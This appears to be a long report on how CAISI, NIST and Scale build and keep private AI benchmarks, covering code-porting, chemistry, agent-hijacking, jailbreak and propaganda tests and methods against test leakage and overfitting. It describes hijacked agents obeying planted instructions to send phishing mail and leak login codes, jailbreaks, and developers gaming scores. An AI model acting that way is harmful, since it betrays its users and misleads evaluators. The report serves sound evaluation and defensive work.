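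Hiding the test cases matters because a model that could see them might write a program that returns 412 for that file and does nothing else. CAISI gives partial credit, so a new version that passes 75 of 100 test cases scores 75%. A high average may therefore include tools that nobody could use, such as a word counter that fails only on empty files. Because of partial credit, CAISI also had to leave PortBench out of its price comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The comparison method could handle only items that a model either solves or fails.

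CAISI limits the amount of text a model can use on each task. It counts text in tokens, the short pieces in which models read and write, and weights them by type:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

Total input is much larger than unique input because an agent rereads earlier text at each step. For example, an agent that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 1 million are unique, counts as using 730,000 tokens (300,000 for output, 230,000 for unique input and 200,000 for total input). The limit is 1 million for PortBench and CTF-Archive, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified.

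The two CAISI publications don't give the number of tasks in PortBench, but the margins of error put a limit on it. If scores between 0 and 1 have an average of m, their variance can't be more than m(1 − m). GLM-5.2 averaged 0.417 with a standard error of 0.045, so the number of tasks should be at most

0.417 × 0.583 / 0.045² ≈ 120.

This assumes that GLM-5.2 attempted every task and that CAISI calculated the error across tasks. The real number could be much lower because partial credit usually makes scores vary less than this maximum.

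Similar public tests give outsiders some idea of the work involved. In bencalvert04's *ProgramBench*, an adaptation of a public benchmark with 200 tasks, the model must also recreate command-line tools and pass hidden tests. It gets the finished program and its documentation but not the source code, so the job is probably harder than a PortBench task of the same size. The two benchmarks test overlapping skills, but a model good at translating code could do well on PortBench and badly on ProgramBench.

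### DualChem and the contractor's experts

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including molecular design and synthesis methods. Experts compiled the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Many chemical methods are "dual-use", meaning people can use them for good or harm. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave FedScoop the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

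Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. With 600 questions, a score of 67% has a standard error of about 2 points, so two of the best models would need to differ by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. FedScoop does not report the question format. Guessing would score 25% if each question has four options and close to zero if the answers are written.

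Scale also examined whether the models recognised the risk. The models' judgements of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dual-use. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Answering a dual-use question is sometimes appropriate. Chemistry students and drug researchers often ask such questions, and a model that refused them all would be of little use to them. The missing pattern is more worrying than the high rate of answers because it suggests that risk doesn't affect whether the models answer. Without the experts' ratings for individual questions, though, outsiders can't tell how many high-risk questions the models answered.

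Sehwag said the team also wanted to study how much a novice could gain from a model, which researchers call uplift. The accuracy scores measure this only indirectly, because no novice takes part. In the biology study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, which suggests that uplift can be large. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A model's score on DualChem could therefore overstate how well an untrained person would do with its help.

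### AITE and the experts who bring their own data

AITE has two tracks. Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them on the datasets. The data provider learns how good the leading models are at its own work without building a testing system. The model provider learns how its model compares with others on data that none of them has trained on.

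This arrangement could bring in material that a contractor would struggle to write, such as measurements from a specialised laboratory. The three tests that NIST launched with all use images:

| Test | What the model must do | Items | Score of the example model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Say how many dots a measurement shows (none, one or two) | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30), mean squared error |
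| Genome variants | Say whether a list of variants is correct | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55–0.57), average error rate |
| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | 0.07 (0.03–0.10), weighted error rate |

A quantum dot is a tiny semiconductor structure that can trap individual electrons. Researchers tune it by adjusting voltages and would like to automate this. The model gives a probability for each of the three possibilities, and NIST compares these with an expert's label. If every label names just one possibility, a model that always answered one third for each would score 0.22 if NIST averages the three errors, or 0.67 if it adds them. The example model did worse than this uninformative answer on two of the three tests if NIST averages the errors, but much better if NIST adds them.

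These are early results from a single model. The evaluation period began in August 2026, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page. NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few tasks are a poor guide to performance on new ones. NIST plans to expand in four phases and eventually wants hundreds of tests, but its pace depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. Justin Zook, a NIST scientist, leads the genome test, so NIST seems to have supplied the data for that test itself. Persuading outside laboratories to prepare and label data for someone else's test will be harder.

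AITE is also voluntary for developers. NIST intends to include open-source models, but a company that expects a poor result from its closed model can decline to participate.

### What the builders publish and what they withhold

| Benchmark | Published | Withheld or not stated |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | The original challenges, number of items, scores | Possibly CAISI's selection of challenges |
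| PortBench | Type of task, scoring rule, scores | Tools, test cases, number of tasks |
| DualChem | Number of questions, subjects, summary results | Apparently the questions and answers |
| AITE | Task descriptions, number of items, scoring formulas, results | The datasets |

FedScoop wrote in its headline that Scale "publishes" DualChem, but Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told the article's reporter that "the data is held out". Both can be true if Scale has published a description and results but kept the questions private. Fenkell's argument that evaluators can trust DualChem depends on the questions staying private, so it will not apply to any that Scale later releases.

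AITE's tests are the most fully described of those with withheld items. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the size and scoring rule of every test, and NIST promises to post every submitted system's results and the name of the organisation that submitted it. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a legal category for sensitive government material that is not secret. Outsiders can therefore examine the design of a test without seeing any of its items.

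CAISI could publish more about PortBench without giving away the tasks. In May 2026 it said it planned to release an in-depth description, but the July assessment has only a short one. CAISI does disclose that its private set of malicious cyber requests contains 30 requests, and it describes what they cover. Disclosing the number of tools in PortBench and the languages involved would help a cheating developer no more than those details do, and it would help readers judge how much to rely on a score.

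### Costs and conflicts of interest

Expert time is a large part of the cost. The eight chemists who checked *ChemExplain* gave 4,800 answers in total. At five minutes per answer, that would be 400 hours, not counting the time to write the questions. The builder of a private benchmark may also have to pay for new questions if the old ones leak. Scale AI argued in 2025 that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, at great expense and too slowly to meet demand. NIST, which isn't selling anything, gives a similar reason for data providers to join AITE, and this lends Scale's argument some support.

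But Scale also works for the companies whose models it tests. Scale says in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) that it has built and run evaluations with the world's leading model builders since 2023. It also supplies them with training data, and the post ends by offering to find experts for customers with a "data bottleneck". In June 2025 Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive.

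This creates a risk of contamination even if everyone at Scale acts honestly. A chemist who writes questions for DualChem might later write training material for a developer and cover the same topics in the same style. The developer would never see a test question, but its model could still improve more on DualChem than on chemistry in general. Training on generated variants had this effect in the MuSR experiment, but that is not evidence that it has happened with DualChem.

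Scale also has a financial interest in how much testing governments buy. Its 2026 post calls outside evaluators the "backbone" of a new national system and urges the government to commission tests from them. Alarming benchmark results help make that case. Scale is right that developers have too much control over what they disclose, but its own 2025 plan had the same weakness. Developers could test their models with Scale and then withhold bad results from the government.

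The division of labour limits some of these problems. Fenkell says the government should analyse the results and make any policy decisions. But the questions could still leak, since Scale's own staff worked on them. CAISI could check for leaks by having its own experts write a smaller set of chemistry questions that Scale never sees. If models from Scale's customers did noticeably better on DualChem than on the new set, and other developers' models did not, CAISI would have good reason to investigate.

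## What non-public tests cover that public ones do not

Private tests also let evaluators cover subjects that they could not safely publish, or that matter more to a government than to most benchmark authors. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 used three private benchmarks of this kind, which measure security and safeguards instead of general ability. HijackEval tests whether an agent follows instructions planted in its data by an attacker. The other two are a set of malicious cyber requests and a set of sensitive biology questions. CAISI has also tested how often models repeat the Chinese government's narratives.

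### Reasons for withholding the material

The safety argument for keeping tests private is strongest for attacks that work. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents. It then released 95 attacks that had worked on an open-weight Qwen model. Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* explains that the company considered them safe to publish because they had failed against every closed model. Anyone running that Qwen model is still exposed to them. CAISI and UK AISI received the full set of attacks, and Gray Swan withheld part of it from developers so that the benchmark would stay useful.

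The argument is weaker for harmful requests, since a question usually reveals much less than its answer. But CAISI grades answers against a list of relevant keywords for each question, which could serve as a rough outline of the answer. Publishing the requests would also let a developer train its model to refuse those requests without making it refuse similar ones.

Questions about Chinese politics are safe to publish. Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* released prompts on subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* says CAISI tests this subject because America's AI Action Plan called for evaluating whether Chinese models align with state narratives.

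### HijackEval

In agent hijacking, an attacker puts instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing what its user asked. CAISI ran earlier experiments on AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agent hijacking, and added tasks of its own. In HijackEval, the model works as an agent in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the attack succeeds, so lower is better.

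CAISI uses two kinds of attack. The first kind comes from public sources, and CAISI tries 31 of these attacks with four malicious tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents). For each of the 12 combinations, it uses one set of scenarios to find the attack that works best on a model, then measures that attack in another set. If it used the same scenarios for both steps, the chosen attack's score would partly reflect luck, as a model's score does when a developer releases whichever version scored highest.

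The second kind comes from a program that searches for attacks tailored to each model. CAISI records the success rate of the best attack so far as the program tries more candidates; a robust model withstands many attempts.

Tailored attacks are necessary because resisting a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. In Gray Swan's competition, participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks on the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A model could therefore resist every attack developed against weaker models and still be easy to hijack with a new one.

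In September 2025, CAISI found that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those using US frontier models to follow instructions planted to hijack them. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for US models.

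GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the public attacks hijacked it. This could mean that the model is robust in general, or that Z.ai trained it on these attacks or similar ones. The tailored attacks are better evidence of general robustness. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of them than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. However, CAISI ran the tailored attacks with only one malicious task and one hiding place, repeating the search five times, so GLM-5.2's advantage over other open-weight models might not hold for other tasks.

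### Malicious cyber requests

CAISI's cyber safeguards benchmark has 30 single-message requests. They cover planning attacks, writing harmful code, sabotage and evading common defences. Every request states a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security professionals have legitimate reasons to do many of the same things.

CAISI first sends each request as written. It then adds a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, and reports results for the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on each model. Other language models judge whether each response fully complies. CAISI also measures how many of the relevant keywords the response contains, since a response may comply but contain nothing useful.

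In the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US reference models, according to NIST. In the 2026 evaluation, GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests with or without a jailbreak, and the best jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed. The two evaluations used different jailbreaks and perhaps different requests, so they cannot show how much Chinese developers' safeguards have improved.

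Thirty requests are enough to distinguish 94% from 8%, but not to rank two models that both refuse most of the time. If a model complied with three of the 30, its score would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26%. CAISI also does not mention using separate requests to choose the best jailbreak, as it does for HijackEval. If it used the same 30 to choose the jailbreak and score the models, luck would make every model look slightly less safe than it is.

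The private requests are also narrow because they state a malicious purpose, which people who misuse a model can leave out. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark, that involve building working attacks, and counted how many messages the model completed before refusing, up to 300. GLM-5.2 never refused, which showed a limit of its safeguards that the private requests had missed.

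It is debatable whether GLM-5.2 should have refused, since defenders also build such attacks to test their systems. DualChem deliberately uses similarly ambiguous requests, which are harder to score because experts have to decide which ones a model should answer.

### Sensitive biology questions

CAISI says less about its biology set, which it describes as "select sensitive biological queries" without giving their number or topics. It tests models on these queries with and without jailbreaks, and measures the models' compliance and the detail of their answers, but not accuracy.

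Suppose two models each write a page in reply to the same question. One page is correct, and the other uses the right technical terms but gets the procedure wrong. Both models could receive the same score. Equal scores are reasonable in a test of safeguards, which are supposed to stop the model from answering at all, but they are a poor measure of danger because the second reply might mislead a would-be attacker.

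GLM-5.2 answered these questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models. This shows that its safeguards block less than those of the US models, but not that its help would be more effective. To measure effectiveness, CAISI would need experts to write or check correct answers, and the answer key would probably be more dangerous than the questions.

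CAISI also tested the US and Chinese models under different conditions. It left the US models' system-level safeguards on, including separate filters for dangerous subjects where the developer uses them. It added no such filters to the Chinese models, because someone running the downloaded weights wouldn't have them either. The results therefore compare the models as the public can use them, and the gap may come from the filters as much as from how the developers trained the models. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals trained into the model, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model.

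### Chinese state narratives

For this test, CAISI asks a model questions on politically sensitive subjects and checks the answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of talking points the model agrees with. If the model agrees with one of four talking points on one question and none of four on another, its score is 12.5%.

The 2025 version had 190 questions in English and Chinese on subjects such as Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading narratives as the US reference models. TechRepublic reports that DeepSeek V3.1 echoed these narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3% for US models.

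In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI used more questions and more talking points, and it added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warns that the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Kimi repeats twice as much propaganda in Chinese as V3.1. In the example above, adding a third question on which the model repeats two of four talking points would raise its score from 12.5% to 25%, although the model had not changed.

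To compare models fairly, CAISI has to run them on the same version of the test. It did this for some older models, including R1-0528, which scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. V3.1 wasn't in the December comparison, so how it compares with Kimi is unknown.

Outside testing partly supports CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions in Chinese, while the original R1 did so for only 30%. R1-0528 more often gave stock replies that evaded the question and resembled official statements.

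The evidence on language is less consistent. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, an investigation of three Chinese chatbots, used over 100 prompts and got almost the same results in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. CAISI, however, found a large difference between Chinese and English for Kimi. The findings may differ because companies add filters to their chatbots that aren't in the downloadable weights, which CAISI used for its DeepSeek tests. The investigation also counted refusals, and DeepSeek's chatbot refused most often. CAISI's short definition of its score does not mention refusals. If a refusal counts as containing no talking points, a heavily censored model could score close to zero.

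A low score may also be a poor measure of the risk behind the test, that widely used Chinese models could gradually spread Beijing's views. American companies often train their own models on the outputs of Chinese ones, which is called distillation. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports an experiment in which CTGT, a company that sells distilled models, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. In Semafor's example, a DeepSeek model denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, but the model distilled from it said the evidence showed they existed. CAISI's score for an original model may therefore overstate Beijing's influence on people who use products built from it. CTGT has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its experiment covered only one distilled model.

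### Coverage by domain

In the GLM-5.2 assessment, all nine benchmarks of general ability except PortBench were public, while all three security and safeguards benchmarks were private. In the DeepSeek V4 evaluation two months earlier, CAISI described two of nine benchmarks as held-out, PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set.

| Domain | Public tests | Non-public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability | ExploitBench, CTF-Archive | A simulated company network, used on Kimi K3 |
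| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
| Science | GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience | None in these two assessments |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025, PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 | None in these two assessments |
| Abstract reasoning | None in these two assessments | ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private, May 2026 only) |
| Agent hijacking | AgentDojo | HijackEval |
| Cyber safeguards | Ten ExploitBench tasks, used to count refusals | 30 malicious requests |
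| Biology safeguards | None in these two assessments | Sensitive questions, number not stated |
| Chemistry | WMDP-Chem | DualChem |
| State narratives | Webster's 1,156 prompts | CAISI's questions, apparently unpublished |

CAISI's private tests cover little of what most people use models for. PortBench tests one kind of programming task, and in mathematics and science CAISI used only public questions. The tests also cover few languages. The narratives test covered four by December 2025, but CAISI does not say which languages its cyber and biology sets use, and they are probably in English. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in another language, and an English-only set would not reveal this.

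It is also hard to tell how well the items represent the real risks. UK AISI and CAISI listed several differences between the simulated network and a real one, such as the lack of active defenders. CAISI does not explain in similar detail how it chose the 30 cyber requests or the biology questions. Experts could rate how closely each request resembles actual misuse, and CAISI could publish the average ratings without releasing the requests.

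Outside checks have mostly tested what models can do, with less evidence on safeguards. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's own narrow cyber tasks, which agrees with CAISI's estimate, but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. On safeguards, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 moderately robust to public jailbreaks. The Straits Times later reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that Anthropic found relatively simple techniques could get around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor that Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic tested a different model and competes with Z.ai, but the two findings together are a reason to test GLM-5.2 with requests and jailbreaks that CAISI did not choose.

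## How a private test is kept unseen while it is used

A private benchmark becomes less reliable with use because developers can learn from both the questions and the scores. An evaluator has to show the model the questions, so a company that runs the model on its own computers receives them. The evaluator usually reports the score afterwards, and even a company that receives only scores can try many versions of a model and keep the one that happens to suit the test.

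### What the developer receives

For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Z.ai and DeepSeek models on its own servers, so the PortBench programs left its control only when it tested American models through cloud services. CAISI doesn't say whether the developers or cloud companies such as Microsoft ran those services, so the developers may never have seen the prompts. If they did, any benefit would go to future OpenAI and Anthropic models and would make Chinese models look further behind.

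The prompts contain only part of a test. For PortBench, the model receives the original program, while the hidden test cases stay with CAISI. But a developer with the program could run it to produce its own test cases. For a multiple-choice question, the developer would get the question without the official answer, but could ask an expert to answer it. Agent tasks reveal more, because the harness sends the model the result of every command, including the contents of any file the model opens.

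Researchers have exposed many benchmarks in this way. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for private benchmarking, cites a survey which found that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have leaked test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Together, these papers may have leaked about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. The survey counted data that researchers sent under terms that did not rule out training on it, so it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the data.

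Training on such prompts can greatly raise a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. A hundred PortBench programs would be a tiny share of a developer's data, though the developer could generate many variants of each.

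Contracts can limit this. AI companies' standard terms for business customers generally bar the companies from training on customer data without permission, but let them keep the data for a while to check for abuse. Some customers can arrange for the company to keep nothing. In its assessment, CAISI doesn't say which terms applied, how long anyone kept the prompts, or whether the companies' staff could read them.

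A promise not to train on the prompts also does not rule out other uses of them. An employee who read the logs might notice that the model was bad at porting programs to a particular language and order more training data for that language. A developer could also train on the prompts by mistake, since benchmark questions can be hard to recognise among users' prompts, as Rajore and colleagues point out. Leaked items could then spread to other models, because companies train models on the outputs of other models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists this practice among the possible causes of indirect contamination.

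### What a developer can learn from scores

Suppose a private test has n items, and a developer submits k versions of a model that each have the same true success rate, p. The versions' scores differ only by luck. If they are independent, the best one will on average be about

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where c is the expected largest value among k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 versions, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. For models that can solve half of all such problems, this gives:

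| Versions tried | Expected best score, 100 items (%) | Expected best score, 1,000 items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 52.4 |
| 100 | 62.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | 66.2 | 55.1 |

The developer never sees an item, and the chosen version will score about 50% on new items. Testing 10 versions produces nearly half the gain in score that testing 1,000 does. A longer test also helps, because using ten times as many items cuts the gain by about two thirds.

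A developer can gain more by combining versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a test with yes-or-no answers. The attacker submits many random sets of answers, discards those that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote among the rest. Each remaining set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 100 items and 100 random sets, the vote should score about 70%, compared with 62.5% for the best single set, but it would still score 50% on new items.

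In Blum and Hardt's attack, the attacker has the questions but not the answers. The attacker can do without the questions too if allowed to submit a program that uses the wording of any question to produce an arbitrary but repeatable yes or no. A serious company is unlikely to do this, but it might do something similar by accident if it made many small changes to a model, kept those that raised the score and combined them.

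*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst used the same holdout set to choose measurements for a classifier and then to test it. The data were 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than half the time. Half of the examples were for training and half were the holdout set. The analyst kept measurements that seemed to predict the labels in both halves, then built a classifier from 500 of them. The classifier was over 63% accurate on the holdout set but only 50% accurate on new data.

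### How often this happens

When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found little sign of the serious overfitting they had expected after years of tuning models on the same test sets. They had reason to expect it, because according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual statistical guarantee becomes worthless once there are as many submissions as test items, if each submission can depend on earlier scores. Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14% lower, which *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes largely to differences between the old and new images. Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) cautions that this rules out the most dangerous form of overfitting but not every form.

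Competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests, gave a similar result. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), teams' rankings on the public leaderboard were a good guide to their rankings on data the organisers had kept back. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes that this may be because competing models tend to make the same mistakes. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) suggests that it may also be because a test with many possible answers is harder to overfit than one with two.

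This is less reassuring for private tests of AI models, which are much smaller than ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images. By the formula above, the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain only 0.7 points on ImageNet, compared with 16 points on a 100-item test.

There is also evidence that AI companies test many versions of their models. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena before the company released Llama 4. The site let selected companies test models privately and publish only the score they preferred. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them, although each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, but that does not make the test with identical copies unfair.

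The study's simulations are less useful, since one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another reports a gain of about 50 from testing 20. Chatbot Arena also differs from a private benchmark because its users keep writing new prompts, so a developer can't tune a model to a fixed set of questions. The developer can still benefit from luck and from learning what users like.

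### Limiting what the scores reveal

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it clearly beats the developer's previous best. Suppose the required margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 60%. A version that scores 64% is still reported as 60%, so the developer can't tell whether it was slightly better or worse than before. A version that scores 67% is reported as 65%, because the Ladder rounds to the nearest 5. The reported score can rise only about 20 times, however many versions the developer submits.

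With k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error on an ordinary leaderboard grows with √(k/n), while the Ladder's grows roughly with the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would multiply the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by 10 and the Ladder's by about 1.3. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically, using a statistical test of whether the new submission is better than the old one.

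The Ladder was tested on 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle photography contest. It swapped two of the top ten submissions on the final ranking and reordered three on the public one, but neither change was statistically significant. The contest had little overfitting to begin with, so the test mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to a ranking that is already reliable. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the mathematics and from its success in withstanding the simulated attack.

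The Ladder assumes that the evaluator knows who is submitting. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. The Ladder also suits CAISI's work poorly because it never reports a score below the developer's previous best, and CAISI must be able to report when a new model is worse than the last one.

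The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues takes a different approach. The evaluator needs two sets of items of the same kind, one that developers can use freely and one that they never see. It runs each submission on both:

1. If the two scores are close, for instance within 4 points, the evaluator reports only the score on the open set. The developer learns almost nothing about the hidden set except that the scores agree.
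2. If the scores are further apart, the evaluator reports the score on the hidden set with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget reaches zero, the evaluator stops answering.

The evaluator also adds noise to the 4-point threshold so that a developer can't work out the hidden score by submitting models close to it. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting. Hardt (2015) says in *The reusable holdout* that the number of safe uses grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden items, so doubling the items allows about four times as many uses.

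Few AI benchmarks are large enough for the formal guarantee. The published theorem requires about a million hidden items to keep ten answers within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, on a budget of one. The experiment worked with 10,000 items because it used looser settings than the proof allows. PortBench has at most about 120 tasks and apparently no public counterpart, so CAISI could not use the method for it.

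Simpler limits are more practical. Kaggle restricts how often teams can submit and keeps part of the test data for a final ranking after the contest closes. It also rounds scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't affect Blum and Hardt's attack. Guarding against the attack would require rounding more coarsely than about 1/√n, where n is the number of test items. For a 100-item test that is 10 points, which would hide most of the differences evaluators want to measure. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score, including those of unreleased models, and cap the number of versions a company can test at once, perhaps at three. Publishing every score seems the better rule, because readers could see how many attempts a company had made.

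CAISI's published assessments reveal few scores, since each covers only a few released models. The risk is greater in its work with American developers. CIO Dive reports that the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after release. If CAISI gave a company PortBench scores for three equally good versions and the company released the one with the highest score, that version's score would be about 4 points too high on average. CAISI could avoid this by withholding private scores until the company had chosen which version to release.

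### Keeping the questions away from the developer

The most direct protection is to run the model on the evaluator's own computers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. This requires the model's weights and expensive hardware. CAISI used several types of Nvidia data-centre processors. It ran a compressed version of the model because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. CAISI warns that tests through the companies' own services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Questions can still leak if the model has internet access, for example if an agent pastes part of a question into another company's search engine.

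NIST's face-recognition tests extend this approach to commercial software. Developers send NIST a compiled program, which runs without revealing its source code. NIST runs it on sequestered images, which developers never receive, such as photographs from visa applications. It also limits how often each developer can submit. NIST's AITE programme now offers what MeriTalk calls a "sequestered testing environment" for AI models. Unlike a face-recognition program, though, a frontier model is too large to run on an ordinary server. Its weights are also among its developer's most valuable property, so the developer would have to trust NIST to keep them safe.

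To reduce the need for such trust, Rajore and colleagues built a system, also called TRUCE, that supports five arrangements. Two of them rely on the model's owner or the test's owner to be honest. The table lists the other three, with the costs of running Llama2-7B, a small open model, on a 5,153-item language test.

| Arrangement | Who or what both sides must trust | Seconds per item | Total data transferred |
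|---|---|---|---|
| Third party runs the test | The third party | 0.0530 | 26 GB |
| Secure hardware | The chip and its security features | 0.0535 | 26 GB |
| Encrypted computation | The cryptography, and that both sides follow the protocol | 12.3 | 199,000 GB |

With secure hardware, the developer encrypts the model and the evaluator encrypts the questions, using a key that belongs to a protected area of a processor. The processor decrypts both inside that area, runs the test and releases only the results. Even the company that owns the machine can't see the model or the questions, provided the chip has no security flaws. In one trial, the protection added about 1% to the running time.

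Encrypted computation keeps the model and the questions apart. The two sides' computers exchange scrambled messages and jointly work out the result, which takes about 230 times as long as an unprotected test. That figure comes from 2024 timings of a small model with 100-token inputs. If time and data transfer grew only in proportion to length, an agent task with a million tokens would take the same model about 34 hours and transfer nearly 400,000 GB. Both sides also have to know the model's architecture, which companies with closed models often keep secret. The method has probably become faster since 2024, but secure hardware looks far more practical for tests like PortBench.

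In March 2026, CAISI signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data that organisations can't share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to test AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential, for commercial or national-security reasons, for example. They will use OpenMined's PySyft software. It lets researchers analyse non-public data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*.

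The agreement covers research, and NIST announced no results with it. The announcement doesn't mention PortBench or any other existing test. It names only applications that measure AI's effects on workers and productivity, and these measurements might need confidential company data. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published more than three months later, describes only ordinary cloud services and CAISI's own servers.

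None of these arrangements stops a developer from learning from the scores. A company could submit 100 encrypted versions of a model and release the one that scores best, so even an evaluator with secure hardware needs to limit submissions.

Checking the quality of a private test also exposes some of its items. Rajore and colleagues describe an audit in which the benchmark's owner first commits to every item cryptographically, so that it can't change any of them later. An auditor then inspects a random sample. If more than 5% of the items were bad, a sample of 100 would include at least one bad item more than 99% of the time. But 100 items would be most or all of PortBench.

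### Marking and replacing items

Some benchmark builders put a canary in their files, which is a long random string of characters that should appear nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it was probably trained on one of the files.

Markers depend on the developer's cooperation, and they fail if someone copies a question without the string. If an evaluator uses a company's cloud service, including the marker in each prompt would help an honest company remove the questions from its logs, but it would also help a dishonest one identify which prompts to keep.

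An evaluator can also retire items after a certain amount of use. It should record which companies have received each item, because an item sent to OpenAI may still be new to Z.ai. Retiring items separately for each company would make them last longer, but the evaluator would then be testing different companies' models on different items.

New tasks also need to match the old ones in difficulty. If the new tasks in PortBench were easier, every model would seem to have improved. CAISI could compare their difficulty by running GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek models on both sets. It holds their weights, so the models won't change between tests and the tasks won't reach their developers.

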